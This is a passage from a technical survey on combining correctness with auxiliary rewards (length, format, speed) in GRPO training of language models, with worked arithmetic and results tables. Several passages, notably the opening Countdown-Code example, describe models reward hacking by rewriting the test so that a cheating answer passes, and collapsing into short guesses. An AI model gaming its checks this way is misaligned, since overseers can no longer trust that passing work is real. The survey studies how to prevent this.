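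Replacing the product with the sum made little difference in bug fixing, where small edits already look more human and D rewards them gradually. On Countdown-Code the sum did much worse. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a cheating response always gets C = 1 and has D = 0.02, while an honest attempt gets C = 1 on 20% of tries and has D = 0.5. The average rewards are:

| Behaviour | C + D | C(1 + D)/2 | C × D |
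|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the test | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Honest attempt | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Only the product rewards honest responses more than cheating ones. The gated rule, which did best in Li and colleagues' experiments, would give a cheating response about half the maximum reward, because that response passes the check. Damani and colleagues didn't try the gated rule.

The two sets of experiments have opposite results because a "correct-only" response means different things in them. In Li and colleagues' mathematics runs it is a long, correct answer, and the model lost the signal it needed when such answers earned no reward. On Countdown-Code it is usually a rewritten test, so withholding the reward removed the incentive to cheat. That protection depends on training the discriminator on mostly honest examples, and Damani and colleagues caution that it won't always work.

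The product may also have been easier to learn from in the bug-fixing experiments. The model could already solve about half of the problems, and even a complete rewrite got some credit if it passed the tests. Li and colleagues' models almost never received a reward at the start, and the minimum rule gave long correct answers a reward of 0.

### Gates for partly right answers

Many tasks have a graded correctness score. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a collection of documents, and scored its answers with F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference. An exact match gets 1, while the answer "Pierre Curie" gets 0.5 if the reference is "Marie Curie".

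Verma first added four behavioural terms to F1 in a weighted sum. One rewarded answers that the retrieved documents support, and the others penalised the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. After 500 training steps, the agent's answer exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed into very long, truncated responses. The collapse happened again after Verma doubled the length limit, so the limit was not the cause.

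The replacement multiplies the behavioural terms by a gate that opens as the answer improves:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × A

Here A is the weighted total of the four behavioural terms and can be negative. σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. The formula equals F1 × (1 + σ(F1) × A), which is the gated rule C(1 + λA) with a λ that grows slightly with correctness. The table shows the reward for good behaviour (A = 0.5) and bad behaviour (A = −0.5).

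| F1 | Gate, F1 × σ(F1) | Reward if A = 0.5 | Reward if A = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.37 | 0.63 |

A wrong answer that shares no words with the reference gets no reward for good behaviour. But "Pierre Curie" opens the gate almost halfway, so a partly right answer with good behaviour can score higher than an exact answer with bad behaviour (0.93 versus 0.63 in the table). A developer who wants exact answers first could open the gate only above a threshold, but this would give less guidance for answers that are close.

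Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this is no advantage in GRPO, which never differentiates rewards. The smooth gate is useful because it gives an almost correct answer some credit for good behaviour.

Gating a penalty also removes it from completely wrong answers, even after twenty searches, so the penalty gives the agent no incentive to stop early on questions it can't answer. If A falls below −1.37, an exact answer gets a negative reward, which is lower than the reward for a completely wrong one. Damani and colleagues' first condition, that the second factor must never be negative, applies here to 1 + σ(F1) × A, so the penalty weights must be small enough to keep it positive.

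Verma reports that the gated agent stopped gaining reward at the expense of accuracy, and that removing the gate made training worse but didn't always cause a collapse. The size of the improvement is uncertain because two evaluations of the final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference. Verma warns that the gate doesn't help when F1 is close to zero on almost every response, because the gate then stays closed.

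### Checking the format before the answer

So far, correctness has decided whether the auxiliary reward counts. Some developers use the opposite order, so that format decides whether the answer counts. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on Mistral's reasoning model of the same name, sets these conditions:

- The response starts with a tag that opens the reasoning section, and it contains exactly one pair of opening and closing tags.
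- In mathematics, the final answer is in a box in the answer section.
- In programming, the answer section has at least one code block that names its programming language.

A response gets 0 if it misses any condition, and its answer isn't graded. If it meets them all, it gets 0.1 and its answer is then graded.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) treats format as a bonus. A correct answer gets 1.0 and a wrong one gets 0, with 0.1 added to either if it is well formatted. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore still gets 1.0, whereas it would get 0 if format were a precondition.

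The 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer is an ungated auxiliary reward, so GRPO magnifies it in groups with no correct answer. This does much less harm than magnifying a brevity reward, because the model can format a careful solution as easily as a guess, so the bonus teaches the format without favouring guesses. Once every response is well formatted, the 0.1 no longer affects training.

A format precondition with no bonus could be very slow to learn. The NVIDIA tool-calling model started with the right format on 4.74% of test cases. At that rate, about 68% of groups of eight responses would have no well-formatted response, so the whole group would get 0. In the other groups, a well-formatted response would still earn nothing unless it was correct. The 0.1 bonus rewards the format itself, so the model can learn it first.

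*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which trains agents to pursue goals in conversation, uses a harsher version. It multiplies a well-formatted response's answer score by a length factor, both between 0 and 1, and gives a badly formatted response a reward of −2.

Under GRPO, a large format penalty can shrink the effect of differences between answers. Suppose one response in a group of eight earns a reward of 0.9 and the other seven earn 0.3. After normalization, the best response has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38. If one of the seven breaks the format and gets −2 instead, the advantages become +1.00 for the best response, +0.26 for the six other correctly formatted ones, and −2.57 for the badly formatted one. Training then makes those six mediocre responses more likely only because they followed the format.

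Some developers cap the format reward to keep correctness first. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a response can earn up to 0.75 for format, less than the 1.0 for a correct answer, and the paper presents this limit as a protection against reward hacking. But such a cap guarantees that correct answers outscore wrong ones only if the deductions for bad format are also small, and here they include 0.75 for writing imaginary user messages and 0.6 for leaving the reasoning empty. If the two rewards are simply added, a correct answer with both faults can get 1 + 0.75 − 1.35 = 0.4, while a wrong but well-formatted one gets 0.75.

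### When the checker makes format a precondition

A developer can impose a format precondition without writing one into the reward formula. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) defines its reward as a weighted sum of correctness, length and format, but its correctness check uses only the text inside the answer tags. A response with the right answer outside the tags therefore loses the whole correctness reward as well as the format points, and it would still lose the correctness reward if the format weight were zero.

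The same applies to any checker that looks for a marked answer. The checker in *Structure Over Scale* removes other formatting tags and accepts different ways of writing the same number, but it still requires the final answer in a box. A limit on response length can also make finishing within the limit a precondition. If a response is cut off before the model writes its boxed answer, the checker gives it 0, even if the reasoning up to that point was right. Long attempts are the most likely to be cut off.

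When a model starts out with poor formatting, these hidden preconditions mean that some of the early rise in measured accuracy may come from learning where to put the answer. The preconditions affect composition rules more directly, since a response that puts its answer in the wrong place can lose the entire reward of 1.1 even when format has a weight of only 0.1.

Mathematical proofs have no short final answer to extract. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to verify whole proofs, and adds a check on the verifier, called meta-verification, to reduce false reports of errors.

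## Normalising each reward separately, and correct answers that are pushed down

The rules described so far combine the rewards into one number, which GRPO then normalises across the group. A developer can also normalise each reward separately across the group and add up the results. The two methods give different advantages because group normalisation discards the size of the differences between rewards.

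### Two responses and two rewards

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group of two responses and two binary rewards, where the first response earns neither reward. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second response earns one reward, and 0 and 2 if it earns both. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because the standard deviation (calculated by dividing by G − 1) doubles along with the difference. The second response therefore gets no more reinforcement for earning both rewards than for earning one.

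Their method, GDPO, has three steps:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the weight of its reward and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

Totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71 after the second step. With totals of 0 and 2, each reward contributes its own ±0.71, so the advantages become −1.41 and +1.41. The third step stops the advantages from growing when a developer adds more rewards, and some of the team's runs failed to converge without it. The sums in each group already add up to zero, so this step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which leaves their signs and ranking unchanged.

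Dr.GRPO also separates the two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Unlike Dr.GRPO, GDPO can separate responses with equal total rewards, but it doesn't always do so. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that each earn one of two rewards, the first two earning one reward and the third earning the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they state that GDPO does not. But the normalised values are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for one reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the other, so GDPO separates these responses only if the two rewards have different weights.

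### The weight hidden in the normalisation

For correctness and one auxiliary reward with weight w, the second step gives

(C − mean(C))/σ_C + w × (A − mean(A))/σ_A

where σ_C and σ_A are the standard deviations of the two rewards in the group. Multiplying everything by σ_C doesn't change the ranking or the signs, and it turns the expression into C + w(σ_C/σ_A)A minus its group mean. GDPO is therefore still an additive composition, but its effective weight, w × σ_C/σ_A, changes from group to group.

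The standard deviation of a binary reward is largest when half the group earns it and shrinks when almost nobody or almost everybody does. The table gives the effective weight on brevity for groups of eight with w = 1.

| Correct responses | Short responses | Effective weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.66 |

Suppose the one short response in the second row is a wrong guess and the four correct ones are long. The guess gets an advantage of +1.65 and each correct response gets +0.62. GRPO on the plain sum would give all five the same advantage, so separate normalisation favours the guess here.

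Small weights work better under GDPO than under GRPO, though. When every response in a group is wrong, correctness contributes nothing, so the three short guesses in the earlier all-wrong group get 1.29 × w. With w = 0.001 that is about 0.001, compared with +1.29 under GRPO. The final rescaling doesn't make this value large again unless almost every group in the batch is all wrong. In the earlier pair of groups with one correct answer between them, GDPO with w = 0.001 gives attempts an average of +0.11 and guesses −0.19 before rescaling, the same as the gate. With w = 1 the averages are −0.66 and +1.10, so training moves towards guessing. For these sixteen responses, the two averages are equal at a weight of about 0.15.

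### Tool calling

Tool calling is the clearest case for putting rewards on an equal scale, because its correctness reward has six times the range of its format reward and can dominate a raw sum. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four responses per prompt, and tested them on the public Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
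|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO on the sum | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | Untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO on the sum | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GRPO without the division reached about the same correctness reward in training as GDPO but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable training, but the difference in scale may also be responsible. When all four responses score the same on correctness, GRPO's division makes a difference in format about as large as the correctness differences in other groups. Without the division, the format difference stays small by comparison. A larger weight on format might have fixed this, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

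GDPO improves accuracy modestly over GRPO, by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one. The comparison also shows that distinguishing more reward combinations isn't enough by itself, because leaving out the division does that too.

### Mathematics with the 4,000-token limit

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues used groups of 16 and gave equal weight to correctness and the ungated length reward. The table compares accuracy on AIME and average accuracy across the five benchmarks.

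| Model | AIME: untrained | AIME: GRPO | AIME: GDPO | Average: untrained | Average: GRPO | Average: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% |

GDPO beat GRPO on AIME with all three models and left fewer responses over the limit, but all three ended less accurate than before training. The Qwen3 model lost 6.8 points. The 1.5B model's correctness dropped early in training under both methods, but under GDPO it recovered further and kept rising, whereas under GRPO it declined again late in training.

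Lowering the weight didn't reliably put correctness first. For the 7B model, GDPO scored 53.1% on AIME with a weight of 1.0, 54.4% with 0.75, 53.8% with 0.5 and 54.7% with 0.25.

Gating the length reward made a larger difference. GDPO then normalises correctness and the gated reward separately. The table gives the 7B model's results.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy | Average over 4,000 tokens |
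|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GDPO, ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| GDPO, gated, weight 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

With equal weights, the gate raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model, but also raised the share of over-length responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Gated GRPO reached 56.8% at best, with 51.2% of its responses over the limit. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain equals about one and a half problems. The gain on the five-benchmark average is smaller, at 1.6 points, but covers more questions.

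Part of GDPO's advantage with a gate may come from easy prompts. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO's normalisation cancels out the size of the bonus, but GDPO still applies the bonus's weight.

The programming experiments support the same conclusion about priority. When the rewards were the share of tests passed and a gated length reward, GDPO beat GRPO on all four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 points, with nearly the same share of over-length responses. Liu and colleagues then added the ungated reward for running without errors. GDPO's share of tests passed fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, and its lead over GRPO disappeared, though it still had fewer crashes and over-length responses. Separate normalisation had given the easy third reward full influence, which reduced correctness.

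### The same idea with a 200-token limit

Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues proposed as a defence against reward hacking. Like GDPO, it normalises each reward within the group and adds the results, but it does not rescale over the batch. Li and colleagues used equal weights and ungated auxiliary rewards. The table gives MO-GRPO's pass@4 alongside that of the other equal-weight methods.

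| Auxiliary reward | Model | Correctness only | Sum, GRPO | Sum, Dr.GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.174 | 0.151 |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.217 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.132 | 0.148 |
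| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.391 | 0.372 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.123 |

MO-GRPO collapsed almost exactly as the plain sum did. With the brevity reward, both models ended up writing 9-token answers. Dr.GRPO did little better, with average lengths of 29 and 9 tokens. The 60-millisecond reward was a partial exception, because the 4B model trained with MO-GRPO wrote programs that were both correct and faster than the human solution 20.8% of the time, close to the gated rule's 21.5%. But it solved far fewer problems overall.

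On the Llama models, separate normalisation sometimes did worse. With the 128-token limit, the 8-billion-parameter model kept reasoning under the plain sum, but under both MO-GRPO and Dr.GRPO it ended up only guessing, with accuracy below 30%. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Dr.GRPO kept about 55% accuracy while the plain sum and MO-GRPO collapsed.

Li and colleagues didn't run GDPO itself, but the rescaling they left out is unlikely to explain the collapse, since it only multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor. The length limit and the starting models are more likely causes, and the effective weight on brevity gives a rough idea of how much they matter. If all the problems in a set were equally hard, the 7B DeepSeek model's starting rates would give brevity a weight of 0.56 on MATH and 1.4 on AIME. The two Qwen models' starting rates with the 200-token limit would give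 1.6 and 2.1. Accuracy suffered more where the weight was higher, although four cases can't rule out other explanations.

In the two-reward model, separate normalisation protects correctness in some settings but not others. MO-GRPO can give an auxiliary-only and a correct-only response different advantages in the same group, so Li and colleagues' theorem about equal weights doesn't cover it. They computed its expected updates numerically instead, for groups of eight. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the policy that started at 45% attempts and 5% guesses reached 99% guesses after 7,186 updates, sooner than under GRPO. With η = 0.2, it learned to attempt the problem under MO-GRPO but still learned to guess under GRPO and Dr.GRPO.

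The difference comes from how rare short answers are. If attempts are almost never short, a guess gets a large normalised score for brevity. The guess loses this advantage once attempts are short often enough. The table gives the compatibility η above which a policy that almost always attempts the problem continues to do so.

| Primary success rate ρ | Compatibility needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.087 |
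| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 or lower | above 0.6 |

Above the threshold, the outcome still depends on the initial policy. At ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.2, a policy that started with 50% attempts and 20% guesses learned to guess. So separate normalisation with equal weights protects correctness only on prompts that the model already solves reliably, and only if some of its correct answers are already short. Li and colleagues didn't test MO-GRPO with unequal weights, although the arithmetic above suggests that separate normalisation helps most in that case.

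### When a correct answer gets a negative advantage

Under correctness-only training, a correct response never gets a negative advantage. Adding a second reward removes this guarantee, even with a gate. For example, under the gated rule with λ = 1, a group of eight might contain six short correct responses, one long correct response and one wrong response.

- The rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their mean is 6.5/8 = 0.8125.
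- The standard deviation is 0.348.
- Each short correct response gets (1 − 0.8125)/0.348 = +0.54.
- The long correct response gets (0.5 − 0.8125)/0.348 = −0.90.
- The wrong response gets (0 − 0.8125)/0.348 = −2.33.

The optimiser makes the long correct response less likely, although its advantage would have been +0.38 with correctness as the only reward. Dr.GRPO also gives it a negative advantage (−0.31). GDPO with equal weights gives it −1.35 before the final rescaling, so separate normalisation doesn't solve this problem.

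Under the gated rule, a long correct response gets a negative advantage whenever λ times the number of short correct responses exceeds the number of wrong ones. Here any λ above 1/6 is enough. Under a weighted sum, response i gets one despite being correct whenever

w × (mean(A) − A(i)) > 1 − p

where p is the share of the group that is correct. Both conditions are easier to meet as more of the group is correct, so this happens most on easy prompts.

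Pushing down a correct answer isn't always harmful. In the group above, short answers are usually right, so a developer who wants brevity would want the model to replace the long answer with a short one. It also doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' theorem for the gated rule, which concerns the average advantage of a genuine attempt, not the advantage of each correct response. But the push against long reasoning may spread to prompts where the model needs it, since the same parameters handle every prompt.

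### Normalising correct answers among themselves

*DRPO* (2025) identifies these negative advantages as the main reason why adding a length reward to GRPO lowers accuracy. Its remedy has three parts:

1. Use the length reward only to compare correct responses with one another, so that wrong responses don't affect the comparison.
2. Define a target distribution over correct responses. This distribution maximises the length reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model's current distribution.
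3. Train the model to tell this target distribution apart from the wrong responses. The target has a closed-form solution, so the method can reuse the model's own samples with adjusted weights.

The first part wouldn't be enough by itself. In the group of eight, the six short correct responses raise the mean above the long correct response's reward, while the wrong response lowers the mean. Normalising among the seven correct responses alone would give the long one −2.45.

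The target distribution keeps the length reward from turning a long correct answer into a negative example. The standard solution to this kind of problem multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(A/τ), which is always positive, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1 and a length reward of 1 for short responses and 0 for long ones, the six short responses get a factor of 1.10 and the long one gets 0.40. Reducing τ to 0.2 lowers the long one's factor to about 0.01, so a long correct answer counts for very little, but its weight is still positive.

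Experiments on mathematical reasoning compared the method with six others for shortening responses. On GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the method wrote 77% less and lost 1.1% of performance. A competing method shortened responses by 68% and lost 4.3%. Long reasoning matters least on simple questions like these.

### Letting correctness set the sign

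*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach for models that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. It gives +1 for a proof that Lean accepts and −1 for one it rejects, then adds a length reward and a repetition reward, each between −1 and 1, with equal weights. In a plain sum, a correct proof that is long and repetitive can score close to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, while a short, wrong proof without repetition can score close to +1.

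They call their replacement the equal-right advantage. It works as follows:

1. Add up the weighted auxiliary rewards of each response.
2. Rescale the totals within the group so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If they are all equal, use 0.5 for each. Call the result S.
3. Give a correct response an advantage of +S and a wrong one −(1 − S).
4. If the group's pass rate is above a chosen threshold, use ordinary group normalisation instead.

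Correctness determines whether training pushes a response up or down, and the auxiliary rewards determine how strongly. The table shows several methods applied to the group of eight, assuming the wrong response is long and the pass rate is below the threshold. Only the signs of the values are comparable between methods.

| Method | Short correct | Long correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
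| GRPO, gated, λ = 1 | +0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 |
| GDPO, gated, before rescaling | +0.96 | −1.35 | −4.38 |
| Equal-right advantage | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The long correct response gets zero. Yan and colleagues' formula gives zero to a correct proof with the lowest auxiliary score in its group, although they say that every correct proof gets a positive signal. If the wrong response had been short, it would also have got zero.

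They trained Goedel-Prover-V2, an 8-billion-parameter prover, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the share or number of problems solved and the average length in tokens on three benchmarks of increasing difficulty.

| Training | MiniF2F | MathOlympiadBench (360 problems) | PutnamBench (644 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 84.6% | 60 | 25 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8%, 9,641 tokens | 61, 28,693 tokens | 27, 30,148 tokens |
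| GRPO, sum of all three | 83.2%, 7,903 tokens | 59, 14,906 tokens | 24, 26,216 tokens |
| Equal-right advantage | 85.3%, 9,008 tokens | 62, 15,632 tokens | 31, 28,510 tokens |

The sum produced the shortest proofs but solved fewer problems than correctness alone on every benchmark. The equal-right advantage solved slightly more than correctness alone and still shortened the proofs, by 46% on MathOlympiadBench but only by 5% to 7% on the other two benchmarks. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Yan and colleagues trained each method on the mix of problems that suited it best, with 30% hard problems for their own method and 20% for both versions of GRPO.

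When every proof in a group fails, their full method also draws new groups of responses, up to a limit. If a later group contains a successful proof, the method takes several extra update steps on that group. The full method solved 46 PutnamBench problems, compared with 41 when the extra sampling and updates were used without the equal-right advantage.

### What the GDEPO proof assumes

Yan and colleagues also offer a proof that a correct response can get a negative advantage under a weighted sum. It makes three assumptions:

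- Correctness and the auxiliary rewards are independent of each other.
- Each group contains both correct and wrong responses, and their total rewards aren't all equal.
- Every reward has a positive weight.

They claim that a correct response gets a negative advantage exactly when the average total of the correct responses is below the average of the whole group. One direction is right, since if the correct responses average less than the group, at least one of them must be below the group's mean. The other direction is wrong. In the group of eight, the correct responses average 0.93 and the whole group averages 0.81, yet the long correct one gets −0.90. (The plain sum C + A gives the same advantages here, because the wrong response is long, so the example fits their setting.)

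Their condition is much stricter than necessary. It holds only if the average auxiliary reward of the wrong responses exceeds that of the correct ones by more than the weight on correctness. Under the independence assumption the expected difference is zero, so a gap that large could arise only by chance in a small group. The assumption also excludes the case that worries developers most, in which short answers are wrong more often than long ones. Correct responses can still get negative advantages, and the previous section gives the exact condition in terms of w and p.

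The remedy has two weak points. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, three of them short and five long, and length is the only auxiliary reward. The short ones get 0 and the long ones −1, whatever weight the developer gives length. Training makes the long responses less likely, and because probabilities must add up to one, the short ones become more likely. Drawing new groups until one contains a correct proof makes all-wrong groups rarer, but some prompts will fail every time. The second weak point is the switch to ordinary normalisation above the threshold. As Yan and colleagues write the formula, it normalises only the auxiliary rewards there, so a short wrong proof in a mostly correct group would get a positive advantage.

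## Weights that change during training or by prompt

The rules so far fix the auxiliary weight before training and use it on every prompt. But a hard prompt can become easy as the model learns, and after a hundred steps nearly every response may earn an auxiliary reward. Some developers therefore adjust the weight based on the training step, the model's accuracy, the difficulty of the prompt or a target for the auxiliary quantity.

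### Warm-up

A warm-up starts the auxiliary weight at zero and raises it to its full value over the first T steps. The linear version at step t is

λ(t) = λ_max × min(1, t/T)

Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, use this schedule for models that answer questions about images. The model first writes a knowledge graph, which is a list of facts such as "angle A has angle B". It then answers the question again from the graph alone, without the image. The reward for a compact graph is

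C/(1 + λ(t) × L)

C indicates whether the answer from the graph is correct, and L is the length of the graph divided by the average length in the fine-tuning data. At λ = 0, every correct answer gets a reward of 1. At λ = 1, a correct answer from a graph of average length gets 0.5, and one from a graph twice as long gets 0.33. Chen and colleagues want the model to learn to build a valid graph before they penalize its length.

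The gate protects correctness by giving a wrong answer 0 at every step. The warm-up is there because a model can't usefully shorten its answers before it has learned to get them right.

Chen and colleagues normalise each reward separately with GDPO, which would cancel much of the warm-up if λ(t) appeared only in the reward. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, half from graphs with L = 0.5 and half from graphs with L = 1.5. The normalised length rewards are +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.01 or 1. Chen and colleagues also multiply the normalised advantage for the graph-based answer by λ(t)/λ_max, which restores the gradual increase. The remaining weight, 1 − λ(t)/λ_max, goes to the rewards for format and for answering with the image in view, so by the formula those rewards have no weight once the warm-up ends. They report about 2% higher accuracy on average with GDPO than with GRPO, but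 this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the warm-up.

When the reward is a weighted sum, C + w(t)A, GRPO's normalization cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong. Even with a linear warm-up, short guesses in those groups get their full advantage as soon as w(t) is above zero. Keeping the weight at exactly zero for a while would avoid this.

After the warm-up, the reward is the ordinary sum with w = λ_max, so its best policy is the same as if the weight had been fixed at that value from the start. Under Dr.GRPO, a weight of 0.2 no longer makes guessing the better policy on prompts the model has learned to solve 40% of the time, but it still does on prompts the model solves 10% of the time.

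Li and colleagues' theorem about equal weights holds for any starting policy, including one produced by a warm-up, so a warm-up can only delay the takeover when the weights are equal. With smaller weights, a warm-up can change the outcome, since their largest safe weight for GRPO at ρ = 0.5 was higher when the policy started with mostly attempts than when it started with mostly guesses. On the hardest prompts, no tested weight was safe from either start.

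Li and colleagues didn't train a language model with a warm-up. The closest evidence is their 30-billion-parameter model, which learned to solve problems but lost the ability late in training under the reward for negative answers.

### Auxiliary rewards that have become constant

Sometimes a developer doesn't need to reduce the weight because the reward stops affecting training by itself. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, prove a version of this for GRPO. They write the total reward as C + f(t), where f(t) is an auxiliary reward that depends on the training step, and assume that f(t) equals a constant c after some step. If a fraction p of responses are correct, the mean reward is then p + c and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), the same as without c. The advantage is

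(C + c − (p + c))/√(p(1 − p)) = (C − p)/√(p(1 − p))

which is the advantage from correctness alone.

If f depended only on the training step, it would always cancel, because all the responses in a group come from the same step. In practice, auxiliary rewards differ between responses, so they cancel only when every response in a group gets the same reward, as happened when every response met the 4,000-token limit.

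Format rewards often become constant, and a schedule that removes one would then change nothing. But the proof requires the reward to be exactly constant. If 1% of responses break the format, 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one that does. In a group of eight correct answers, one badly formatted answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whatever the format weight is, so GRPO penalizes the bad format as heavily as it would the only wrong answer in a group. The weight works as intended in a mixed group. With four correct and four wrong answers and a format weight of 0.1, a badly formatted correct answer gets +0.84, the other correct ones +1.05 and the wrong ones −1.00.

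Occasional pressure of this kind is usually welcome for format, but it can be harmful for brevity. Suppose the model has collapsed into short guesses, and one response in a group of eight is a long attempt. With equal weights, the totals are:

| Response | C + A |
|---|---|
| Short wrong guess | 1 |
| Short lucky guess | 2 |
| Long correct attempt | 1 |
| Long failed attempt | 0 |

The long correct attempt never scores above the group's mean. If all seven guesses are wrong, every response has a total reward of 1 and the model learns nothing from the group. If one guess happens to be correct, the long correct attempt gets a normalized advantage of −0.38. A long attempt that fails among seven wrong guesses gets −2.65. The brevity reward has no effect while every response is a guess, but it discourages reasoning whenever the model tries it again.

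A smaller weight helps only partly. For any weight between 0 and 1, a lone attempt among seven wrong guesses gets an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, so its average advantage is positive only when it succeeds more than half the time. This threshold is close to Li and colleagues' numerical result that, starting from mostly guesses, no tested weight was safe at ρ = 0.45 or below.

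### Switching the reward off when accuracy drops

A weight can also respond to accuracy. Zhu and Li describe Short-RL, a 2025 method that turns off the length penalty when the accuracy of the current batch drops. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty gradually instead:

λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η × (acc_t − acc_ref))

Here acc_t is the accuracy at step t, acc_ref is a reference accuracy, and η sets how fast the penalty adjusts. This η is not the compatibility from the two-reward model. The penalty grows when accuracy is above the reference and shrinks when it is below.

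The choice of reference matters because the length penalty keeps growing as long as accuracy exceeds it. Training therefore pushes for shorter responses until accuracy falls to the reference. If the reference is 55% and correctness-only training could reach 70%, the schedule may give up those 15 points of accuracy for shorter responses.

Under GRPO, turning the penalty off completely also works better than shrinking it. If the penalty applies to wrong answers too, it keeps putting pressure on groups where every answer is wrong until its coefficient reaches zero.

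Batch accuracy can also hide a collapse on hard prompts. Suppose 80% of the prompts have a solve rate of 85% and the other 20% have a solve rate of 10%, for an average of 70%. If the model starts guessing on every hard prompt and is always wrong, the average falls only to 68%. In a batch of 256 independent responses, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.9 points, so the trigger would probably miss the change. It would detect a collapse on all prompts, but perhaps only after the model had learned to guess.

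Zhu and Li also report that *Light-R1* (2025), which trained mathematics models with up to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, capped its reward for shortening to prevent an early collapse in length. *Light-R1* describes the growth in response length during training as stable. All responses short enough to reach the cap get the same reward for shortening, so this reward doesn't lead GRPO to favor even shorter ones. But if wrong answers can also earn the reward, short guesses can still score higher than long failures in a group where every answer is wrong.

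*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a model to judge code over several turns, and combines a switch with conditions on the group. The length penalty is on only during certain phases of training, and even then it applies to a response only if:

- the response earned a raw reward of at least 0.9,
- it is longer than a threshold based on the upper quartile of lengths among the group's best-scoring responses, and
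- at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward.

The penalty never applies to a failed attempt or to a rare success on a hard problem. In a group of eight, at least two responses must share the top reward before the penalty applies.

The researchers continued training from one checkpoint with and without this control. With it, responses became shorter, fewer timed out, and a late decline in average reward disappeared. In a comparison run with the penalty always on, the median response fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the rate of successful "hacks" (programming-contest inputs that make someone else's program fail) fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. These results are direct evidence for using phases, although they come from few runs. The other conditions already prevent the penalty from rewarding failure, so the phases seem to protect exploration.

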